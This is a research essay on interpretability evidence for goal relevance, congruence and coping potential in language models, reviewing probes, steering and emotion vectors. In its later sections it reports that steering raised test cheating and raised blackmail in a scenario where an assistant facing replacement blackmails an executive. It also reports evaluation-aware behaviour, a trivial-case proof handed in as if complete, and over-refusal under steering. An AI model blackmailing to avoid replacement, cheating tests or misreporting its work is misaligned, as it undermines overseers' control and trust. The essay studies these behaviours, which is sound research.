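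The labels also aren't really unsigned, because "high stakes" in these texts nearly always means possible harm. A probe could therefore do well by detecting danger, and would probably miss a very good opportunity. It can also respond to single words. When a user asked if it was wrong to fetch a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", the probe scored the message as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency".

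In later work, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained similar probes on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Their best score was 0.996 on texts like the training examples but 0.774 on real conversations, where 0.5 is chance. On those conversations, steering made the model more likely to judge a situation high-stakes but hardly changed its replies. A direction can evidently affect a model's answers about stakes without much changing what it does.

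A relevance probe may also be harder to train. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the scores of high-stakes probes by only a few hundredths of a point on the same scale, but lowered the scores of probes for whether a reply followed its instructions by up to 0.21. Following instructions is a relation between a reply and a request, much as relevance is a relation between an event and a goal, so relevance might also need a larger and more varied training set.

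The Tylenol test, in which the signal for "terrified" rose with the dose, has the same limitation as the high-stakes labels. The difference in signal between the two doses was largest just before the assistant's reply, which would fit a model preparing a worried answer. But an overdose is dangerous to the user whatever the assistant is trying to do. A goal-swap version would keep the 8,000-milligram dose but ask the assistant only to translate the message into French. If the signal rose just as much, the vector might represent danger to people in general, or the assistant might care about the user's safety during any task.

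### Relevance to the model's own goal

None of these experiments isolates relevance to a goal that the model itself pursues. Song and colleagues come closest to isolating relevance, but it is relevance to the user's question. McKenzie and colleagues leave to future work probes for situations that are "high-stakes for the AI itself". They suggest that these probes should cover large upsides as well as risks, which would make the probes properly unsigned.

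Swapping the instructions can't show whether a goal is the model's own or its user's, because a model has to represent what its user wants in order to obey. A better test would use the grid without a door, where the key was useless and GPT-OSS-20B took it in only some runs, despite having the same instructions in all of them. Researchers could compare the activations from runs that had reached the same square, just before the agent turned towards the key or away from it. If a relevance probe trained on other tasks gave a higher reading at the key in the runs where the agent went on to take it, the instructions couldn't explain the difference. The reading might still reflect a passing distraction rather than a goal, so the researchers would also need to move the key and see whether the agent followed it.

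## Goal congruence: whether an event helps or hinders a goal

The frost forecast is bad news for the gardener and good news for her rival. Goal congruence captures this difference. If the goal reverses while the event stays the same, a signal for congruence should change sign.

Other properties of an event can look like congruence even though they don't depend on the goal in this way. Four are especially easy to mistake for it:

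| Event | Property | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A job applicant gets a warm, complimentary rejection letter | Pleasant wording | Hinders |
| A burglar discovers that the alarm is broken | Moral disapproval | Helps |
| A mathematician finds a valid counterexample to the theorem she hopes to prove | Truth | Hinders |
| A doctor becomes certain that her patient's cancer has returned | Confidence | Hinders |

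A good answer from a chatbot usually serves the user's goal, but it is also usually true, confident, polite and morally acceptable, so a probe trained on good and bad answers could be detecting any of these properties. Reversing the goal separates congruence from truth, politeness and morality, because the event's truth, wording and morality stay the same. Confidence is harder to rule out, since an agent may be more confident of reaching one goal than another, so researchers also have to compare cases in which the agent is equally confident.

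### Rewarded and punished moves in a neutral maze

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, avoided most of these confusions by using reinforcement learning to train language models in a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. The model chose one of four directions at each step. It gained 20 points for reaching a triangular ruler ("gold" in the paper), lost 10 for reaching a card index ("mold"), and lost 0.1 for an ordinary step onto a receipt. Training continued until the models were good at the maze.

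They then averaged the models' activations over moves that led to each kind of tile. The vector for rewarded moves is

*v*(gold) = *a*(gold) − [*a*(mold) + *a*(path)] / 2

where *a* is the average activation and "path" means an ordinary step. The vector for punished moves swaps gold and mold. As a control, they computed the same two vectors from the models as they were before the maze training.

After training, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.85. Some of this comes from the formula, which would give −0.5 if the three kinds of move were all equally different from one another, whatever the moves meant. Han and colleagues therefore also subtracted only the path activations. Equally different moves would then give +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. The activations for rewarded and punished moves seem to lie on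 opposite sides of those for ordinary moves, as we would expect if the model represents something like congruence.

Outside the maze, the punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely and aligned with negative emotion concepts, while the reward vector did the opposite. The control vectors showed this pattern only faintly.

Steering had broad effects on tasks unrelated to the maze. Adding the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty and refuse more harmless requests. They also backtracked excessively, abandoning one line of reasoning for another. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

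A vector for gloominess might also explain all of this, so the reward vector's link to success is more informative. On maths problems and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models' activations lay further along the reward vector when their answers were correct. This held even among answers given with similar confidence, so the vector must track something besides confidence.

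Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with different model families, sizes and training algorithms, and the effects persisted. Their most useful control for finding goals swapped the emoji, so that some models earned points for reaching the card index and lost them for reaching the ruler. The effects followed the reward, so reaching a card index was on the bad side of the axis in one model and on the good side in another. This comes close to passing the goal-swap test.

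However, the swap compared separately trained models, so it doesn't show that the sign would change if one model's goal changed during a conversation. To test this, researchers could tell a model trained to reach rulers to collect card indexes instead. The axis would reflect what training had favoured if the model's activations still marked rulers as good, or the current goal if they switched to marking card indexes as good.

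On the exam questions, the goal was always to answer correctly, so an answer was congruent with the goal exactly when it was true. This would not hold if a teacher asked for a worked solution containing a plausible mistake for her students to find. The mistake would make the solution wrong, but it would help meet her request.

### Did training use an axis that already existed?

Han and colleagues interpret the axis as "functional welfare", a measure of whether things are going well for the model, given what it is trying to achieve. They don't claim that the model feels anything. They argue that the axis exists before reinforcement learning, which then uses it. Their main evidence is that vectors from a maze-trained model have the same steering effects on a copy that was never trained on the maze. The effects also appear in models that have had only pretraining, the initial stage in which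 a model learns to predict text.

A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, davidafrica, in *functional-wellbeing*, repeated the maze training and measured the similarity between the two vectors in the later layers:

| Model | Similarity of the reward and punishment vectors |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, early in training | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, after mastering the maze | −0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | −0.54 |
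| Llama 3.1 8B, which did not master the maze | +0.09 |

The change in Qwen3-14B is impressive. The result for Qwen3-4B is less impressive because it is close to −0.5, the value that three equally different kinds of move would produce. The replication suggests that the axis emerges only in models that master the task, but a single failed run with Llama is weak evidence for this.

Another experiment supports the idea of an existing axis but suggests that training changes what the axis does. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a valence vector from short passages about states such as contentment and dread. They had models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", then process the same text again with the vector added only during the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked each model which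 zone it would continue in. Five of the seven models leaned towards a zone after positive steering and away from it after negative steering, even though the text was identical.

Berg and Kaiser also compared OLMo-2-32B at successive stages of training. The valence direction hardly changed after pretraining, but at first it had almost no influence on the model's choices. Most of that influence appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. A model may therefore represent good and bad well before that representation has much influence on its choices.

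So there is fairly good evidence that a good/bad axis exists. It is less clear that the axis measures progress towards the model's own goals, and there are at least three other ways to read the maze results.

The axis may mark mistakes rather than setbacks. Most of the effects remained when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so rewards aren't essential. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that even in reinforcement learning, the reward usually arrives after the network has processed its input and affects only how its weights change. The activations at a punished move therefore can't be a reaction to the punishment. They could reflect an expectation that the move will turn out badly, or they could mark it as a move that the model has learned not to make. Changing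 the maze after the model makes the right move, so that it ends up on a punished tile, would distinguish these possibilities because the model would face a setback without having made a mistake.

The axis may also come from human stories. Butlin suggests that evaluative representations in language models come more from modelling personas than from reinforcement learning. People whose plans fail often become unhappy, doubt themselves and give up, and models steered with the punishment vector behave in roughly the same way. Maze training may have linked bad moves to a general concept of things going badly for a character. The model would still be evaluating its moves, but it would have learned the accompanying reactions from stories about people.

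Finally, *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* (2026) argues that the axis mixes monitoring success, such as noticing that a move in a maze was bad, with the separate matter of overreacting to failure, such as refusing a harmless request. This mixture makes goals harder to infer because only the monitoring depends on the goal. A low reading might mean that an event hindered the agent's goal, or only that the agent had started to write like a discouraged person. The paper also warns that pushing a failing model up the axis might make it register failure as success.

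### Confidence in the current approach

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a related direction in Qwen3-8B without training the model. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. In the first paragraph the assistant wrote after working out the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the dash from those after it.

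The resulting direction separated text before success from text after it for 25 new rules, scoring above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The text after the dash also comes later in the paragraph, so position may explain some of this separation. But position can't explain the results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The reading was higher on the response "yes" than on "no" when the researchers asked whether an answer was correct, and lower when they asked whether it was incorrect, so the direction doesn't just respond to agreeable words. The reading also fell sharply just before the model changed course with words such as "Wait".

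Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the axis measures how desirable something is. They used DPO to train 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest reading in 36% of trials, up from 21%, close to chance. The reading rose this way only on the word in the assistant's answer, not on the word in the user's list. Steering an option upwards along the axis in the user's list also did not make the assistant choose it more often. They conclude that the axis probably reflects how confident the assistant is in its own course of action, not how desirable the word is.

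This makes the axis more like state value than an evaluation of a particular event. If a user tells a coding agent that she has deleted a failed test, the axis may not respond while the agent reads her message. It might respond only when the agent begins to write its next step, and the measurement would then also depend on the agent's confidence in that step.

The guessing game does involve goals, because the same dash would count as success under one rule and be irrelevant under another. But the researchers did not keep the text fixed and reverse the rule, which would test whether the sign changes with the goal. They could do this by comparing "include a dash" with "remove all dashes" on the same finished paragraph.

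### Neurons that predict success

The closest counterpart of congruence in reinforcement learning is the temporal-difference error. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for state values and temporal-difference errors in models that were mostly solving maths problems. They define the value of an unfinished solution as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there.

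To find this value, Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict it from one layer's activations. They ranked the individual activations, or neurons, by the size of the weights connecting them to the probe, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted the value about as well with only the top 1%, which they call "value neurons".

Before the model starts to write, these neurons may reveal little about whether it will succeed. Their predictions averaged a score of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, but the length of the question alone scored 0.62, and it did better than the neurons for the smallest model. The early signal may therefore mostly reflect how difficult the problem looks. Predictions made at the end of the answer were better, mostly scoring above 0.8.

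Xu and colleagues measured temporal-difference errors by dividing each solution into paragraphs and having the model finish the solution several times from the end of each paragraph. If 30% of attempts starting just before a paragraph succeeded, and 80% of those starting just after it did, the error for that paragraph would be about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors and named its most important neurons "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells thought to signal such errors. In their examples, the activation of one such neuron rose at a key insight in the solution and fell at a logical error.

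The probe's predictions correlated only modestly with the measured errors, averaging 0.28 across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. This average included only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Even so, when the best layer's probe was used to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

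To test whether the value neurons affect performance, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero. The model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, normally solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Neurons ranked highest by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

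Removing the value neurons greatly reduces the model's performance. To find out whether this effect was specific to reasoning, the researchers removed the layer 2 neurons and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy on the easier maths problems in GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. But any damage that made long answers unreliable could produce the same pattern, because a maths solution can run to hundreds of words and one slip can spoil it, while a factual answer may need only a few words. The result for layer 5 is also suspiciously extreme, since a model that had lost only the ability to represent whether a solution was going well should still solve the easy problems. Xu and colleagues describe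 the evidence as preliminary. They point out that a probe trained on different solutions might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations.

The probes transferred reasonably well. When a dopamine probe trained on MATH500 chose the paragraphs, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 94.4%, compared with 90.7% when they were chosen at random. The value neurons also seem to exist before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues found that the top 1% of neurons in the original Qwen-2.5-7B and the top 1% in a version trained by reinforcement learning overlapped by about 44%, compared with about 1% by chance. This agrees with Han and colleagues' view that training uses existing representations.

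None of these experiments reversed the goal. The maths problems always rewarded the correct answer, so a signal for correctness would look the same as a signal for progress. The teacher's request for a flawed solution would distinguish them here too. When the model inserted the mistake, a dopamine neuron's activation would fall if it tracked correctness and rise if it tracked progress on the task. A researcher would have to train the probe on ordinary solutions before testing it on the teacher's task, because a probe trained on that task could learn to detect mistakes instead of progress.

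### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues provide another kind of evidence by comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors with the model's choices. They described 64 activities, ranging from helpful and engaging to unsafe, and asked the model which it preferred in each of 4,032 ordered pairs. They then converted its answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

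Then they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded its emotion vectors as it processed the description. The "blissful" signal correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 and the "hostile" signal at −0.74, so each alone can account for about half of the variation in the model's preferences.

Steering also changed the model's choices. For half of the activities, the researchers added an emotion vector to the model's activations wherever the activity appeared. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size and direction of the steering effect closely matched the vector's original correlation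 with preference (*r* = 0.85).

These vectors evidently influence what Claude says it prefers. But the experiment gave the model no goal that an activity could help or hinder. Moral approval could account for much of the correlation, since the list included fraud and other harmful activities that Claude's training discourages. This could be checked by recalculating the correlations using only the harmless activities. If "blissful" still predicted which of them the model preferred, moral approval would be a less likely explanation.

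A stronger test would change the reason for an activity. For example, a bank could ask the model to write a realistic scam call for a course that teaches elderly customers to recognise fraud. The script would contain the same hostile and manipulative language as a real scam, but a convincing script would serve a good purpose. If the "hostile" signal stayed as high, it would be tracking the script's content and not whether the script helped. In related work, Gilg and colleagues' preference vector changed sign under an evil persona, so at least one evaluative direction depends on which persona is supposed to be choosing.

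The steering results don't settle this either. They show that adding a positive signal makes an activity more attractive, which could happen whether or not the signal normally depends on a goal. Berg and Kaiser's zones are an extreme case, because neither zone served any purpose but the valence vector still changed which one the models chose.

### Why a good/bad axis doesn't identify the goal

Suppose one of these axes does measure congruence. Its reading goes up when a coding agent's tests pass, but it would do so for any goal that passing the tests serves. A general axis responds the same way to success at very different tasks, so the wider the range of tasks it works on, the less a single reading reveals about which goal is involved.

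The reading may also combine several goals. Jiang and colleagues found an example in 20 of the models they had trained to prefer particular words. When asked to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, these models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as the original model did when steered towards high value. Asking for other words had no such effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it. A high reading during a coding task might therefore come from the name of a variable and have little to do with the rest of the code.

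A direction calculated by subtracting one average from another shows which of two events has the higher reading, but not whether the lower one is a setback or a smaller success. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones in models' behaviour. For congruence, researchers could look for the zero point using events that leave the chance of reaching the goal unchanged, then measure how far other events move the reading from there. The zero point might differ between tasks, since an agent that expects to succeed will probably start with a higher reading than one that expects to fail.

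Jiang and colleagues suggest that their axis could help measure a model's goals without relying on the model's self-reports, but one of their own results shows why this is difficult. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama to believe that a fictional company called Wood Labs evaluates AI systems, and to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) when it thought it was being evaluated. Jiang and colleagues gave this model ordinary coding questions under two sets of background instructions, one of which mentioned Wood Labs. The axis reading just before the model's answer was about 0.7 standard deviations higher when the instructions mentioned Wood Labs. Before the training, the two readings were almost the same.

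That could mean the model associates evaluation with reward, which would matter a lot if scoring well on evaluations were one of its goals. But Jiang and colleagues point out that evaluations may also have clearer criteria for success, so the model may have been more confident about what to do. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could make the criteria vague in the evaluation and precise in ordinary use. If the reading were still higher under evaluation, clearer criteria would not explain it.

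## Coping potential: whether the model expects to be able to respond

An agent's coping potential combines its chance of success, its control over the outcome and its ability to adjust to failure. These are often correlated, but each can vary separately.

One way to measure control is to take the chance of success if the agent does its best and subtract the chance if it does nothing. Suppose a coding agent needs its tests to pass by the end of the day:

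| Situation | Chance if it does its best | Chance if it does nothing | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has found the bug and knows how to fix it | 95% | 0% | 95 points |
| The user will mark every test as passed, whatever the agent submits | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The test server is down until tomorrow | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the user is going to mark every test as passed, the agent is certain to succeed but has no control. The outage also leaves it with no control, but it is certain to fail. How well it can adjust to that failure depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as whether the user would be just as happy to get the code tomorrow.

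Experiments on language models rarely separate a model's chance of success from its control, meaning how much its actions change that chance. On a maths problem the two are always equal, because a model that writes nothing has no chance of solving it. A probe for one will therefore look like a probe for the other.

### Predicting success before the model answers

Several groups have trained probes to predict whether a model will get a question right, using its activations after it has read the question but before it starts to answer.

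In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each model from these questions alone, subtracting its average activations on questions it got wrong from its average on questions it got right. The scores below, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, are for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

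| Questions | Direction in activations | Model's stated confidence | Classifier that sees only the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Which country is this city in? | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| When was this person born? | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On the trivia questions, the classifier beat the direction for the other five models. But the direction transferred better to cities and birth years for all six, so it probably captures more than which topics a model is good at. The direction transferred badly to GSM8K, where no model's score was much above 0.6.

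Some of the models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions lay even lower on the direction than those the models tried and got wrong. The direction is therefore related to whether a model tries to answer, as well as to whether it will be right. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not steer along it, so we don't know whether it influences whether a model gives up.

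Probes can do better on maths if researchers train them on maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this for several models, including GPT-OSS-20B, which has settings for how long it reasons before answering. They compared the probes with simpler predictors based on the question's words or length.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Words in the question | Length of the question |
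|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe got worse as the model reasoned for longer. A small neural network still scored 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information was probably still there in a nonlinear form. But the more work a model does after reading the question, the more its success may depend on how that work goes. For an agent that works for hours, researchers would probably need to measure coping potential repeatedly.

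Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 444 programming problems. A linear probe scored 0.88 at predicting whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone scored 0.66, and the probe still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations.

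Di Cicco also showed the model its errors and let it try again up to four times. The model had solved 40% of the problems on the first attempt, but it solved only 5% of the remaining ones on the second. It eventually solved only 20 of the 266 problems it initially failed. A failed test was therefore strong evidence that this model would probably not solve the problem, and a model that tracked its own coping potential should have sharply lowered its expectation of success. Di Cicco wanted to know whether activations changed distinctively when a repair was going to work, but there were too few successful repairs to tell.

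### Ability or difficulty?

A probe can predict success without detecting anything about the model's abilities, because some questions are hard for almost everyone. Di Cicco controlled for length but not for difficulty, and the problems ranged from easy to hard. Coping potential differs from difficulty because it depends on the agent as well as the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an expert and a trainee faced the same computer error, but only the expert could fix it.

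Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how hard problems are for humans with how often a model solves them, using problems from an American school mathematics competition for which they had data on student performance. Linear probes recovered human difficulty better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But the probe for the model's success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty did, so it can't have been measuring only how hard people find a problem.

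The model also wrote longer reasoning for problems that humans find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. If it used an estimate of its own chances of success to decide how long to reason, we would expect shorter reasoning on these problems. The probes may therefore be finding information that the model uses little.

A problem could also be hard for language models in general but not for humans. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training probes on one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. They used three models of similar size from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. If a probe on Llama's activations predicts Qwen's success as well as a probe on Qwen's own activations, the signal can't be specific to Qwen.

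Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on another model's activations predicted whether a model would answer maths questions correctly as well as probes on its own activations did. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three models. But any two models typically both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, which could hide whatever a model represents about itself. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths.

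There is modest evidence that models represent which facts they know, but little evidence that they represent whether they in particular can solve a maths problem. This agrees with the weak early signal from Xu and colleagues' value neurons, which were barely better predictors than the length of the question. Ashuach and colleagues didn't test coding, but it seems more like maths than like recalling facts.

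Researchers could separate ability from difficulty by keeping the problem fixed and changing the model's resources, such as its access to a calculator. They could separate control from both by telling the model that its answer will count as correct whatever it writes. A signal for expected success should then rise, one for control should fall, and one for difficulty should stay the same.

### When "desperate" rises

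The success probes don't measure whether failure matters to the model. The "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Sofroniew and colleagues built from stories about desperate characters, might combine the model's expectation of success with how much failure matters to it, because people become desperate when they badly want something and are running out of ways to get it.

The "desperate" signal rose with failed tests in the summation task. It also rose, while the "happy" signal fell, during a coding session when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens, a large part of its budget, and still had tasks to finish. Running low on tokens doesn't undo completed work, but it leaves fewer ways to finish the rest. The "desperate" signal could therefore be tracking low coping potential, although it could also be tracking bad news.

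Anthropic reported something similar in a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in the model's April 2026 system card (a report on its testing). In one case, the model needed to run commands to answer a simple question, but the tool for running them returned no output. It tried 847 times, including by trying to put the output in file names. The "frustrated" signal peaked early, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose towards the end, while the model wrote and rewrote an apology.

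We might expect this sequence from an agent that meets an obstacle, runs out of ways around it and accepts that it has failed. But the model also wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate", so the signals may have reflected its choice of words.

### Steering with "desperate" and "calm"

Sofroniew and colleagues used two kinds of experiment to find out whether these signals affect behaviour. In one, they gave the model seven coding tasks, including the summation task, with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code.

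In the other scenario, an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that a new system is about to replace it and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this scenario because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never resorted to blackmail, so the rates don't describe the released model.

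The steering strength was 0.1 in the coding tasks and 0.05 in this scenario, as a fraction of the activations' typical size.

| Direction of steering | Cheating on the coding tasks | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | about 70% | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | about 5% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | about 10% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | about 65% | 66% |

These effects are large and broadly consistent across the seven coding tasks. They show that the directions influence whether the model takes a drastic way out.

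The model's writing did not always reveal this influence. When the researchers steered it towards "desperate" on the summation task, it cheated in a composed, methodical tone. When they steered it away from "calm", it wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before it cheated. In the blackmail scenario, steering towards "desperate" did make its reasoning frantic. So someone who only reads what a model writes may sometimes miss a state that affects its choices.

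Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence alone doesn't explain the effect. Appraisal theory might explain it, because in EMA fear gives way to sadness once a bad outcome is certain. A sad agent may therefore believe there is nothing left to save, while a desperate agent still has something to lose and perhaps one way to save it.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, but in those runs Alex seemed confident, had few moral reservations, and didn't seem short of ways to cope. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at first but reduced it at higher strengths, because Alex became so angry that it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage over Kyle. Blackmail evidently can arise in several ways, and only some of them look like a response to low coping potential.

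### Is "desperate" really an appraisal?

In appraisal theory, the "desperate" signal would mean that an important goal is under threat and the agent has little means of coping. Sofroniew and colleagues showed when the signal rises and what happens when they change it, but they did not test this interpretation or vary how much the goal mattered separately from how many options the agent had.

Researchers could separate the effect of the agent's options from that of the failure by keeping the failed test and adding an acceptable way out, such as permission to report that the test is faulty. If the signal then fell, it would be responding to the agent's options and not just to the failure. *ImpossibleBench* hints at this effect, since GPT-5 cheated far less on short problems when its instructions were to stop and report faulty tests. But those instructions may have worked by making it clear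 that cheating was unacceptable, and nobody measured GPT-5's activations.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model may instead represent the kind of situation it is in, such as one where an agent has narrowing options and no viable path, and then produce what usually follows. The "desperate" vector would track this representation because people describe such situations in emotional language. It would then be a rough stand-in for whatever drives the behaviour.

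Peiris cites the composed tone of the cheating transcript, since a truly desperate agent might be expected to sound desperate. This point is reasonable but weak, because people can act out of desperation without showing it. Peiris also cites an episode in Anthropic's system card, in which signals for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose while Claude Mythos Preview presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this odd if the signals are emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But a mathematician who wrongly believes she has a proof will be satisfied too. Appraisals depend on what the agent believes, so this episode doesn't favour either interpretation.

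The two interpretations differ less than they seem to when the aim is to find goals. An agent can have "no viable path" only if it is trying to get somewhere, so a signal for this situation would also imply a goal. But as with the assistant that reads about its own replacement, the model may have recognised a familiar scene from stories, along with the goal that characters in that scene usually have.

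Peiris suggests looking for features linked to cheating in the same transcripts. If these become active before "desperate" rises, or at the same time, then "desperate" is more likely to be a by-product of the situation than the cause of the cheating. The steering results would still show that the "desperate" direction can cause cheating, but it would be less clear whether it does so without steering.

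### Distress after repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied what models write when every answer they give is rejected. They gave nine models various tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and replied to each answer with messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10.

Google's Gemma 27B started calmly, with an average frustration rating of 1.5, but the average reached 5.5 by the eighth turn. More than 70% of these eight-turn conversations involved high frustration, defined as a rating of 5 or more. Some responses degenerated into pleas and strings of sad faces. Google's Gemini models also expressed distress, but the rate of high frustration was below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

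Gemma's greater frustration may come mainly from how it reacts to failure, so it is not enough to conclude that Gemma wants to solve puzzles far more than the other models do. Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave each model the beginning of a response and measured the frustration in what it wrote next. The three were broadly similar before post-training, which then increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

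One of their prompts is directly relevant to the ability to adjust. They told Gemma that it was naturally calm, and that finding a solution and proving that none exists would both be "wins". The average frustration rating fell from 4.3 to 2, although 10.5% of responses were still highly frustrated. Making failure acceptable should raise coping potential even if the puzzle stays impossible. But the prompt also described Gemma as calm, so Gemma may simply have been following instructions. Testing the two parts of the prompt separately would show which one lowered the rating.

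Gemma was then trained with DPO to prefer calm responses over frustrated ones, using just 280 pairs of examples. The share of responses showing high frustration fell from 35% to 0.3% across the study's tests. Gemma did as well as before on tests of maths, science and reasoning, so it had not just learned to give up on hard problems.

Soligo and colleagues think the training did more than teach Gemma to hide its distress. Signs of negative emotion in the model's middle layers also fell, even when it processed the same highly frustrated text. The training also worked when it changed only layers 30 to 35, but not when it changed only layers 40 onwards, which suggests that it affected something earlier than the final choice of words. But when the researchers started the trained model partway through an extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

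The trained Gemma still seems to try to get the right answer, but its words and activations both show much less distress when it can't. A researcher who inferred goals from distress would therefore find this goal in the original model but miss it in the trained one. As with Dr. Tom, an agent can stop showing distress without giving up its goal. Looking inside the model doesn't solve this problem, because training can change the internal reaction as well as the words.

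### What a shortage of options reveals about a goal

A model's low estimate of its chance of success doesn't by itself reveal its goals, since it may represent that it can't solve a puzzle and not care. The estimate is more informative if the model also seems to treat failure as a threat, as the "desperate" signal may indicate. In that case the model probably still has a goal, because an agent that had stopped caring would have no reason to be desperate.

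But this doesn't tell us what it wants, because running low on tokens, like a server outage, is bad for almost any goal a coding agent might have. To distinguish between goals, researchers would need to remove options that serve only one of them:

| Change | If it wants to pass the tests | If it wants correct code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can no longer see the inputs that the tests use | Loses a possible shortcut | Loses little |
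| The agent loses access to the description of what the code is for | Loses little | Loses important guidance |
| The token budget is cut in half | Loses options | Loses options |

If hiding the test inputs made "desperate" rise sharply, but hiding the description didn't, this would suggest that the agent's goal is to pass the tests. The agent would need to know what it had lost, because coping potential depends on the options an agent thinks it has. If an agent had never considered tailoring its code to the test inputs, hiding them wouldn't remove an option it thought it had.

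The events that lower a model's "desperate" signal may reveal more about its goals than the events that raise it. In the episode with the incorrect proof, the user had asked Claude Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The signal rose as the model's attempts failed, then dropped when it decided to set the free variables to zero and prove only that trivial case. This should have brought little relief to an agent whose goal was to prove the inequality in general, so the drop fits better with a goal of having something to hand in.

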